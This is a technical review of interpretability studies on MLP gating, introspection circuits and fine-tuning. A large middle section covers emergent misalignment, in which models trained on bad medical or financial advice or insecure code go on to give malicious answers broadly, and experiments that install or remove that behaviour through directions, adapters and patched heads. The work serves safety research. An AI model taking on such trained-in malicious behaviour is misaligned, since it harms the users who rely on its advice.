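The best case for gating by MLP layers comes from a task in which researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream and ask whether the model detects an "injected thought". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that detection is harder to explain than naming the concept, because models steered towards a concept tend to talk about it anyway. To detect an injection, the model's answer has to depend on whether its activations have been altered.

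*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, can detect concept vectors added to its residual stream. To make each vector, the researchers took the activation at the end of "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They added four times this vector at layer 37, and another language model judged the answers. Across 500 concepts, Gemma reported about 38% of injections and never reported one when nothing had been injected.

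The researchers then tested each later layer by replacing its MLP output with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. Patching that layer's output from an injected run into an ordinary run also made the model report an injection significantly more often. No other attention or MLP layer had this effect when patched. Replacing whole attention layers made little difference. Layer 45 is therefore partly necessary and partly sufficient for detection, although more than 60% of the detections remain without it.

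To examine the MLP layers in more detail, the researchers split them into transcoder features. They ranked these features by how strongly each one directly favours "No" over "Yes" at the last token of the prompt, and called the top 200 gate features. These are mostly in layers 45 to 61. Many are active when nothing has been injected and weaken when the researchers add a concept vector or its opposite, so their activity forms an upside-down V when plotted against the size and sign of the injection.

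Returning the gate features to their ordinary values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This switches the features back on, although the paper calls it an ablation. Conversely, giving the features their weakened values in runs without an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1% of cases. The 200 features that most favour "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either direction. So the model reports an injection mainly because something stops it from saying "No", and much less because something makes it say "Yes".

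One transcoder feature can't produce an upside-down V from the injection alone. Its activity is ReLU(e · x + b), which only rises or only falls as x moves along a straight line. Two earlier features can produce it between them. Suppose s is the signed strength of an injection, one feature has activity ReLU(s), and another has activity ReLU(−s). If both subtract from a gate whose resting activity is 4, then

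gate = ReLU(4 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s)) = ReLU(4 − |s|)

The gate is at 4 without an injection and at 1 when s is 3 or −3. This would explain why opposite injections can both produce a report. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. Both directions led to detection in 23.3% of the pairs, which could not happen if detection depended only on how far the injection moved the stream along a single line.

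The researchers looked for such earlier features, which they call evidence carriers, and found hundreds of thousands of candidates, most commonly in layer 38. A candidate had to become more active as the injection grew stronger, and its output had to point against the gate's input weights. When they reset all the carriers for the highest-ranked gate feature, in layer 45, to their ordinary values during an injection, the gate's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting only the top-ranked carriers had a modest effect on detection, which suggests that many weak signals add up at the gate.

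Features in one set of MLP layers lower the activity of features in another set, and the change affects the answer. This is much better evidence that MLP layers switch later neurons than GPT-2's repetition neurons provided, but it is unclear whether it amounts to routing. In Gemma's gated neurons, a routing signal would act through the gate weights alone, but a transcoder feature has only one set of input weights, so it can't show whether the carriers block a signal or change the signal itself.

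The gate features may not route signals to later components either. They were chosen for their direct effect on "Yes" and "No", so much of their influence probably goes straight to the output. They could also change what later heads or MLP layers read, but measuring the two effects separately would require freezing those later components. Most of the information about the injected concept seems to take other paths. When the model was made to begin its answer with "Yes" and name the concept, returning the gate features to their ordinary values lowered accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these features gate the yes-or-no answer, but not that they control access to the injected information.

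In another experiment, which tested something closer to a routing effect, the researchers trained a single constant vector to improve the model's reports and added it to an MLP layer's output on every run. In layer 29, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts it had not been trained on, still without false reports. The vector is the same whether or not there is an injection, so it can't supply information about one. It must change how later components respond to an injection, perhaps by lowering a threshold. This shows that adding a vector to an MLP layer's output can change later processing in this way, but the vector was trained, and the model's own MLP layers may do nothing similar.

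### What post-training changes

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also compares the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B. The base model reported an injection in 42.3% of runs without one and in 39.5–41.7% of runs with one at normal strengths. The post-trained model reported injections about as often when they were present, but never when they were absent. Post-training seems to have added a default "No" that an injection can override, which is what the gate features would produce.

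The internal comparison supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced MLP outputs in the base model, no layer stood out as layer 45 had. The paper's abstract describes the circuit as absent from base models, but the upside-down V was still present, though much weaker, for the highest-ranked gate feature. It disappeared for two others. The researchers followed the same transcoder features through both models, and a transcoder that fits one model may describe the other less accurately. Replacing the outputs of whole layers avoids this problem, so that test is stronger evidence that the mechanism developed in post-training.

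Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, has public checkpoints from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it reported injections 11.5 points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each of many pairs. After DPO, it reported injections 9.8 points more often when there was one.

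The researchers reproduced this change by training LoRA adapters on the supervised checkpoint for one pass through 5,000 pairs:

| Training | Detection rate minus false-report rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with better and worse answers randomly swapped | +0.6 |
| Imitation of the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with better and worse answers always swapped | −21.8 |

The improvement seems to come from comparing better and worse answers. However, the adapters changed both the attention and the MLP weights, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The gate analysis also used Gemma, while the analysis of training stages mostly used OLMo. The study's own DPO run on Gemma's base model produced a difference of only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 in the official post-trained version. It is reasonable to suspect that preference training creates MLP gates, but no experiment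 has yet tracked the gates through that training.

### Heads that select what the model reports

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object that transcoders only approximate a model's computation and that language models may be unreliable judges. They studied attention heads directly, using a task they could score from a single token. Each prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the altered word, or answer "none" if no word was altered.

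The researchers tested models from the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families with up to 12 billion parameters. Averaged over six kinds of labels, the models named the right word in 44–66% of injected runs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten labels. The models were less reliable without an injection. With randomly ordered digits as labels, LLaMA correctly answered "none" in only 13% of those runs. The researchers also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the accuracy figures don't apply to concepts in general.

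In each model, one or two heads in a single layer strongly influence which word the model names. Zou and colleagues call these router heads. To test the heads' role, they injected a vector at one word but made the router heads attend to the token after another word. Averaged over the label types, that other word's label became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. This intervention changes only the attention weights, so the result is direct evidence that where these heads read determines the answer.

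Another set of 32 attention heads, in somewhat earlier layers, affects whether the model names any word at all. The researchers call them gate heads, but they are unrelated to the gate features in Gemma's MLP layers. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads kept their outputs from an injected run.

To separate the two roles, the researchers took a run without an injection and inserted gate-head outputs from an injection at one word and router-head outputs from an injection at another:

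| Model | Names the word from the gate heads' run | Names the word from the router heads' run | Names any one of the other words, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

When the model named a word, it usually named the one from the router heads' run. But the figures imply that it answered "none" in roughly a quarter to a half of the runs, so these two sets of heads don't fully reproduce the effect of an injection.

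*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single head or attention layer mattered much, which seems to conflict with this result. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. Zou and colleagues alter an earlier word and read the answer at the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry the evidence there. In the other study, the question is only whether an injection happened. That study also tested heads one at a time and attention one layer at a time, and it accepts that attention layers contribute collectively. Zou and colleagues trained a search to find 32 heads that work together across several layers.

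Zou and colleagues did not test MLP layers and say that their role remains to be studied, but one of their results suggests a way these layers could route. They measured how an injection changes the gate heads' keys, for concepts that the models locate well and for concepts they locate badly. The largest component of that change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times bigger for the well-located concepts, while its projection onto the heads' queries was 1.20 to 1.80 times bigger. Whether a head responds therefore seems to depend more on the direction of the change than on its size. MLP layers between the injection and the gate heads can alter that direction, which would be a routing effect through the key. Patching the MLP outputs into the keys alone would test this.

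### A legible program in GPT-2's last MLP layer

Two papers on GPT-2 small use "routing" for something that happens within a single MLP layer. They ask whether a token needs the layer's nonlinear processing or whether a linear transformation would do. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* finds that a few neurons in the last layer closely reflect this division. Seven of them are active for most ordinary tokens. Neuron N2123 fires on 0.5% of tokens when all seven are active and on 94.7% when none are.

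How often each neuron fires does not explain the pattern. The difference between those two rates is 94.3 percentage points, while the largest difference among 1,000 random groups of neurons with roughly similar firing rates was 53.5 points. An untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern. Removing the whole MLP layer also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 43.3% for tokens where the seven neurons were inactive, but by only 10.1% where all seven were active.

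Despite looking like the switch, N2123 signals which kind of processing is under way but doesn't control it, since setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) therefore retreats from the claim in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* that the neuron triggers the layer's full computation.

Balogh sets out the layer's behaviour as a short program with 27 named neurons: the seven that mark ordinary tokens, and twenty that respond to the rest. Removing groups of the twenty shows how little a neuron's activity reveals about its importance:

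| Neurons removed | Share of output size when N2123 fires strongly | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Five that fire together, including N2123 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Ten that lower the scores of wrong candidates | 23% | +1.3% |
| Five that respond to boundaries in the text | 4% | −0.3% |
| All twenty | not given | +2.1% |

The five neurons that produce more than half of the output make almost no difference, apparently because the residual stream already contains much the same signal. Most of the layer's effect must come from the roughly 3,000 neurons that the program leaves unexplained. The measurements are also in some doubt, because both papers report that N2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens for the same model and text, but one counts activations above 0.1 and the other counts those above 1.0.

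*Darkness Visible* also argues that neurons in this layer which other researchers had credited with storing facts are routing neurons. Balogh used the same attribution method on 20 factual prompts, and an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to the 27. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points, which is hard to explain if they store it. But many of these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and". Removing them would make almost any factual answer more likely, so a direct effect on the output explains the result at least as well as routing does.

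GPT-2 small is a base model, so neither paper can show how fine-tuning on narrower data changes such a program. Its last MLP layer also has no later attention heads to redirect. Earlier MLP layers do, but Balogh surveyed all twelve layers and found no comparably tight group of neurons outside the last one.

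## What happens downstream when fine-tuning writes into a few MLP layers?

The studies so far start from a behaviour and search a whole model for its cause. The search is easier if fine-tuning changes only a few known MLP weights, because researchers then know where the change is and only have to find out how later components respond to it. The best-studied models of this kind come from research on emergent misalignment.

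### Emergent misalignment in small test models

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Similarly, a model trained on bad medical advice may encourage crime when someone asks how to make money quickly. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

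Soligo, Turner and colleagues built test models for studying this effect. The simplest is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer chat model, with a LoRA adapter of rank 1 on a single matrix, the MLP down-projection of layer 24. (The base model in these studies is the chat model before the bad training, so it has already had ordinary instruction training.)

This minimal change reliably produces the behaviour. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained the same kind of adapter on half bad medical advice and half harmless chat. Across three random seeds, 27.6% to 29.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with bad financial advice, but questioned other claims about it. A misaligned model seemed to recover after a few dozen examples of good advice, but this recovery largely disappeared once the good answers were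 about as long as the bad ones. They also found that sudden turns in the adapter's weights during training, which earlier work had reported as a signature of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

### Why the adapter writes along one line

Let h be the activations of the layer's neurons at one token, and D the down-projection matrix that turns them into the layer's output. A rank-1 adapter consists of a reading vector a and a writing vector b. With a constant scale s, the output becomes

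(D + s b aᵀ) h = D h + s (a · h) b

Because a · h is a single number, the adapter adds a multiple of the same vector b at every token. The text determines only the size and sign of that multiple.

If the model has only one adapter, everything before it is identical in the base and fine-tuned models when both read the same text. Their residual streams first differ by c b, where c = s (a · h), and all the later weights are the same. Any difference in where later heads read must therefore come from this write. Ignoring normalisation and position encoding, the attention score in a head of the next layer is

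(qᵢ + cᵢ W_Q b) · (kⱼ + cⱼ W_K b)

and the value at the source position is vⱼ + cⱼ W_V b, so the same vector can have both a routing effect and a content effect.

How c varies between tokens also matters. If c were the same everywhere, the key term would raise every source's score by the same amount and the softmax would cancel it, so only the change to the query could redirect the head. The cancellation is not exact in Qwen models, because they rotate queries and keys according to position. The public collection of these test models on Hugging Face, *Model Organisms for EM*, also contains versions labelled as steering vectors. If these add the same vector at every token, comparing them with the rank-1 versions would show how much of the effect depends on c varying.

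There is some evidence that c carries information about the text. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied a version with nine rank-1 adapters, each on the down-projection of a different layer. The values of c in two adapters mainly distinguished medical from non-medical misaligned answers, while those in six others helped to distinguish misaligned from aligned answers on other topics. But before the researchers restricted the analysis to the most informative tokens, the best classifier reached only 69% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The adapters are therefore probably only loosely specialized.

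### Removing the misalignment direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents misalignment. They took the average activation over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones, separately for each layer. To ablate the resulting unit vector v, they removed the stream's component along it:

x ← x − (v · x) v

In the nine-adapter model, removing each layer's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%, and removing a single direction from all layers reduced them to 1%. Removing that same single direction also reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a very different model, which had 336 adapters on attention and MLP matrices and was fine-tuned on reckless advice about extreme sports.

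In the single-adapter model, the adapter writes very little of this direction. The cosine similarity between b and the misalignment direction at the same layer is only 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from b still lowered misalignment by 30%, even though that component has only 4% of the vector's length. Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24 lowered misalignment by 76%, and removing it at every layer lowered it by 98%.

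Ablating the misalignment direction in the stream also removes whatever the base model writes along that direction, including information about the text so far. These reductions therefore do not measure how much of the adapter's effect travels along the direction, and the extra removal could account for the gap between 30% and 76%. Editing b is the cleaner test because it changes only what the adapter writes.

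Later layers seem to bring the adapter's write closer to the misalignment direction. When the researchers added either b or the misalignment direction to the base model, the two resulting downstream changes had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42, well above the level for random vectors. This makes the test model useful for studying routing, because most of what the adapter writes needs further processing before it resembles the misalignment direction. But later MLP layers could do that processing without any change in attention.

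The direction is less general than the transfer to the sports model suggests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. When they rewrote the medical data as programming exercises on the same subject matter for a Qwen model, the new direction's similarity to the original was only 0.46. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model misaligned by medical advice significantly increased its misalignment.

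Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, report a similar reversal during training. Removing a finished model's own direction roughly halved misalignment, from 21% to 10%. But when they steered a model away from the direction while it learned bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, in all three seeds. The model can apparently learn the same behaviour another way, so ablation can show that one trained model depends on a direction, but not that every model trained on the same data must. Some of their other results used only one seed, and they studied only Qwen2.5 models.

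### Changing one layer at a time

A separate replication confined the change to a single layer, though not necessarily to its MLP. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, on insecure code with LoRA adapters of rank 4 or 32. Adapters in layer 21 or 41 produced strong misalignment, those in layer 31 produced a moderate amount, and those in layer 51 produced almost none. All of these adapters made the model less coherent.

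The weak result in layer 51 would make sense if the write has to pass through many later components to have its effect. If training could produce misaligned text just by raising the scores of certain words, a late layer should have been a good place to do it. But the researchers tried only four layers and two ranks, so layer 51 may have failed for another reason.

They then tried to replace each adapter with a constant vector. They recorded how the adapter changed the layer's activations on an unrelated task, averaged the more consistent differences and added the result to the original model. The vectors from layers 21, 31 and 41 produced misaligned answers only when multiplied by about 150, 35 and 20, respectively. At the strengths needed to match the adapters' misalignment, the models were less coherent than the fine-tuned ones. Averaging removes the variation between tokens, so the result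 is weak evidence that this variation matters.

### A search that chose 17 heads

An exploratory study from August 2026 tested which parts of a fine-tuned model have to return to normal before the fine-tuned behaviour disappears. It used cross-model patching, in which the clean base model and the fine-tuned model processed the same text and the researcher pasted activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one. The main test model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice.

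The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units: 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices, each containing an eighth of a layer's neurons. The search had four steps:

1. Rank all units by how much the adapter had changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Paste each of these units in on its own, measure how far it shifts multiple-choice medical questions towards the safe answer, and keep the clear outliers.
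3. Test the remaining units on school science questions, to detect general damage.
4. Add units one at a time, keeping each one only if it improves the medical score without lowering the science score too far.

The search stopped with 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices. Both models and several alternative treatments then answered 36 new medical questions, and a language model rated the answers without knowing where they came from:

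| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 clean heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, with an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Restoring under 2% of the units therefore removed nearly all the unsafe answers. The choice of heads also mattered. Restoring the chosen heads raised the multiple-choice safety score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But it also raised the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so some of the improvement may reflect a general push towards correct answers.

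The researcher repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first attempt barely changed the model, because the limit on science-score losses had rejected nearly every unit. After the researcher tried 13 settings, the search chose 14 units, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. The result therefore extends to another model family, but only after retuning. The study used one seed and one narrow fine-tune per model, and the researcher treats the numbers as worked examples rather than measurements.

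The absence of MLP slices seems surprising, because the study describes its test models as having rank-1 adapters on MLP down-projections. But that description is doubtful. Adapters confined to MLP matrices would leave every attention head's weights unchanged, so the heads would have ranked last in the first step of the search, and 17 of them probably wouldn't have reached the final set. Loos and Eberle (2026) report in *KV-Cache Patching* that the recipe for this family of test models uses rank-32 adapters on all linear modules, including those in attention. The public collection contains both kinds of adapter for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 17 heads may therefore have behaved differently partly because their own weights had changed.

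If the adapters were only on the down-projections, the search would have been very unlikely to find them. Each slice is a group of neurons, and patching in their clean activations changes h but leaves the altered matrix D + s b aᵀ in place, so the adapter still writes along b. In a model with one adapter, patching its layer would have no effect, because h is already the same in both models. To remove the write, the researcher would have had to patch the layer's output after the down-projection. The search shows that restoring certain heads is enough to remove most of the bad advice, but it provides very little evidence about what the MLP layers contribute.

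### Adding the direction to the clean model

The same study tested whether a single direction could make the clean model unsafe. The researcher averaged each model's activations over the same medical prompts, subtracted one average from the other and added the difference to the clean model at layer 15. The added vector was half as long as the residual stream there. A random vector of equal length served as the control:

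| Vector added to the clean model | Safe-minus-unsafe logits (multiple choice) | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +25.1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | +19.9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference between the models | −0.2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Judged by the multiple-choice score, the direction appears to have installed the behaviour almost completely. But in the 15 written answers, it produced only one more unsafe answer than the random vector did. A vector could easily shift an answer option's score by acting directly on the output, without triggering the processing that produces a page of bad advice. Freezing the later components while adding the vector would show how much of the 25-logit change was direct.

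The study's author concludes that the fine-tuned behaviour is easy to remove but hard to install, perhaps because the adapter only overrides safe behaviour that is still present in the frozen weights. Other experiments suggest that this conclusion is too broad. Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced misalignment in up to 50% of answers by adding a direction to the middle layers of the 14-billion-parameter chat model. They found the direction by comparing misaligned with aligned answers, rather than by comparing two models on the same prompts, which may explain why their result differs. Drake and Eberstadt added one model's direction to another model that shared only its pretraining, and got misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, a small but real increase over the roughly 1.1% for random directions.

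Pasting the fine-tuned model's 17 heads into the clean model would be a better test of sufficiency. The author lists success in that test among the results that would overturn the conclusion.

### Do the heads redirect attention or carry content?

Suppose an MLP adapter is the original cause and restoring some later heads removes its effect. The adapter's write may change the heads' queries or keys, so that they attend to different words and collect different information. Or the heads may attend to the same words as before and copy the adapter's vector, or something computed from it, to the positions where the model writes its answer. Restoring a head's whole output reverses both effects, so the 17-head experiment can't distinguish between them.

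The deciding test is to path-patch the adapter's write into one input of the heads at a time. The 14-billion-parameter model with a single adapter suits this test best because the write at every token is exactly c b. The experimenter would run the clean model and add c b only to the chosen heads' query inputs, then only to their key inputs, and then only to their value inputs. Misaligned answers from the query or key run would show routing. If only the value run produced them, that would show that the heads carry content. A new search would have to find heads in layer 25 or later, since the adapter can't affect earlier ones.

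The reverse test would show whether the fine-tuned model depends on the same route. In this test, the chosen heads keep their fine-tuned values but use the clean model's attention weights, or keep their fine-tuned attention weights but use the clean model's values. Both models would have to process the same partial answer at every step, because their attention patterns are not comparable once their texts diverge. At least one run should freeze all attention after the adapter, in case the routing happens in heads outside the chosen set.

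None of the available experiments separates attention weights from values in this way, but two of them narrow the possibilities. Loos and Eberle had the base model write answers while reading the fine-tuned model's KV cache, which stores the keys and values for each token the model has processed. For Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.8% of these answers were misaligned, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and none for the base model. When the fine-tuned model read the base model's cache, it mostly lost its misalignment.

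In the first of these experiments, the base model's own weights computed every query, and about two thirds of the misalignment still appeared. Direct changes to the queries at the answer positions therefore can't explain all of the misalignment. The adapters must have caused much of it by changing the keys, the values or both. The base model's later queries could still have changed after its earlier heads read the altered cache.

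Loos and Eberle also found that a few positions matter far more than the rest, especially the last token of the prompt and other formatting tokens that were the same in every training example. Patching keys and values separately at those positions would take little extra work and show which of the two carries the misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also restored heads to their clean outputs, in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They ranked heads by how far each one, when pasted into the base model, moved its residual stream towards a misalignment direction. Replacing the top five heads in each fine-tuned model gave these rates of misaligned answers:

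| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Five chosen heads restored | Five random heads restored (average of ten sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer, so this is a stronger control than 17 units drawn from anywhere in the model. The result supports the claim that a few heads produce much of the effect, although it comes from nine test prompts and one training run per dataset. But these models had rank-32 adapters on both attention and MLP matrices, and Haseeb and Tahir searched only the heads. Like the 17-head study, their experiment doesn't show whether an MLP write was acting through the heads they found.

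An experiment in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suggests that the change has to be corrected early. The model had been trained in a way designed to block misalignment at layer 20, but about 32% of its answers had become misaligned anyway. Patching in the base model's activations before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching at that layer or later. We would expect this if attention heads in the earlier layers had already read the altered stream and passed on its effects. The result fits both interpretations, because those heads could have passed on either new content or the results of reading from new places.

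### Adapters that improve reasoning

MLP adapters can also matter more than attention adapters when a model has both. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They put rank-1 adapters on all three MLP matrices and all four attention matrices in each of the 64 layers, for a total of 192 MLP adapters and 256 attention adapters.

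These adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but on three benchmarks they recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning.

Ward and colleagues then set each adapter to zero in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. MLP adapters had considerably larger effects than attention adapters, and those on the gate projection had the largest on average. Removing all the attention adapters made the model perform worse, but it still outperformed the original. Removing all the MLP adapters made performance fall sharply, and on one of the three benchmarks the model did worse than before any training.

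That last result does not mean that the MLP adapters contain nearly all of the new ability. The two sets were trained together, so the attention adapters were trained on a residual stream that the MLP adapters were also changing. With the MLP adapters removed, the attention adapters receive inputs they were not trained on and may make the model perform worse. Training each set alone would give a fairer comparison.

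A gate adapter also works differently from the down-projection adapter in the misalignment models. It adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the inputs of the gates, so the activation of neuron n becomes

aₙ = SiLU(gₙ · x + s (a · x) bₙ) × (uₙ · x)

where bₙ is the entry for that neuron in the adapter's writing vector. The adapter opens some neurons and closes others, and the layer's output changes by a different mixture of their output vectors at each token. It doesn't write along one line in the residual stream. This is a kind of switching, but it happens inside the layer, and it may or may not go on to change what later heads read.

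The ablations can't settle that question because they measure total effects on the output. One of the four most important layers was layer 62, which has very few layers after it to redirect, so readout is the more likely explanation there. The other three were layers 44 to 46, which have many attention heads after them and are better places to look for routing. Ward and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by steering along the adapters' directions, but the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see any effect, and the model then became prone to writing "Wait" and reconsidering its steps.

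All of this comes from one model. Its attention adapters would make a routing test hard to interpret because they also change the later heads' own weights. A version trained with only MLP adapters would avoid that problem.

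## Do the layers that fine-tuning changes most do the causal work?

Fine-tuning can change the weights of one layer and have its main effect in another. In the test model with a single adapter, the weights differ from the base model's only in the MLP of layer 24, but the residual stream differs in that layer and every later one. The activations may differ most in a much later layer that amplifies the adapter's output. Patching may have its largest effect at an attention head in between, which collects the altered signal from many tokens. The best place to edit the model to remove the behaviour could be somewhere else still.

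Researchers therefore can't infer one of these places from another. The search that chose 17 heads, for example, kept only the 200 units whose weights had changed most, so it would have missed a unit that had barely changed but passed on most of the effect.

### Changed activations and important components

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared changes in activations with causal importance in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation.

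To measure changes in attention, they ran the same texts through the base and fine-tuned models and compared where each head reads:

ΔA(head) = average over texts and positions i of KL( Aᵢ(base) ‖ Aᵢ(fine-tuned) )

Averaging over a layer's heads gives one number per layer. They also applied the logit lens to each layer's residual stream to see how well it already predicted the right answer. To measure each layer's importance, they ran edge attribution patching on the fine-tuned model, kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer.

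The important connections were concentrated in a few layers. Li and colleagues measured this with a normalised entropy, which is 1 when the scores are spread evenly over all layers and 0 when one layer has the whole score. The entropy for importance ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, which in a 12-layer model would correspond to an even spread over about three to six layers. It was consistently higher for attention change.

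The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the important connections. The logit lens improved mainly in later layers, and the two models' residual streams differed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. Li and colleagues call the relationship between change and importance weak, but the paper's text gives no correlation coefficient for it. The coefficients they report are for other comparisons, such as how similar the ranking of connections in GPT-2 Small stayed when they corrupted the prompts with different placeholder words (ρ = 0.71 to 0.72).

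Neither measure of change shows which weights were responsible. The residual stream in a late layer contains everything earlier layers wrote, so many small changes can add up to a large change even if the late layer's own weights hardly matter. The attention measure ignores what a head copies, so a head that shifts its attention between two uninformative tokens can score highly while its output stays almost the same.

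To check the importance scores, the researchers patched in corrupted values for the 400 chosen connections, and then for 400 random ones. Patching the chosen connections lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for the random ones. The difference was significant for every model and task tested, but patching random connections did surprisingly large damage. Llama-2-7B has more than half a million connections between components, yet patching 400 at random, less than 0.1% of them, lowered its performance by 52–58%.

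This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the 400 chosen connections preserved at least 90% of performance when the researchers zeroed all the others. A random sample would leave nearly all of those 400 intact. The intervention may have disrupted the models in a way that had little to do with the task. The ranking contains information about importance, but the size of the effects is uncertain.

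MLP layers made up a larger share of the important components than of all components. This is probably partly because the analysis compared whole MLP layers with single attention heads, which are smaller.

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task, its performance on a dissimilar task usually fell, and it fell further when the two tasks shared more of their important components (ρ = 0.5 in GPT-2 Small). Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing an equal number of random components might also have helped, because less of the model could change.

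The comparison's main limit is that it measures a component's importance for doing the task in the fine-tuned model. A component that already did this work in the base model can remain essential without changing. A mismatch between the layers that change most and those that matter most is therefore expected if fine-tuning reuses existing components, and it doesn't show that the changed layers are irrelevant to the improvement. To find out which changes caused the improvement, researchers have to transfer weights or activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

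### Copying weights instead of activations

Sun and colleagues used Weight Patching, which copies the fine-tuned weights of one component into the base model and leaves the input unchanged. They studied how instruction tuning teaches a model to follow formatting instructions, such as answering in capital letters, avoiding commas or adding a title. Their main experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

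A whole answer is difficult to score by its logits, so they measured an internal signal instead. They ran the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the residual streams at a fixed position. This gave a direction v for each layer. They then added each direction to the base model and chose the layer where this best restored the instructed behaviour. By default this was layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model. The signal in a model M on prompt x is the similarity between its stream z at that layer and the direction:

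F(M, x) = sim( z(M, x), v )

The restoration score of a component c is the share of the difference between the two models that returns with its weights:

E(c) = average over x of [ F(base with c's fine-tuned weights, x) − F(base, x) ] / [ F(fine-tuned, x) − F(base, x) ]

If the signal is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 after copying one neuron, that neuron's score is 0.25.

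For an MLP neuron, the copied weights are its gate, up-projection and down-projection vectors. For an attention head, only the query and output weights are copied, because several heads share key and value weights in the newer Llama models. The method therefore can't detect when fine-tuning makes a head attend to new positions by changing its key matrix.

Testing every neuron exactly takes far too long, so Sun and colleagues also use a first-order approximation. It works like attribution patching, but the step is a change in weights:

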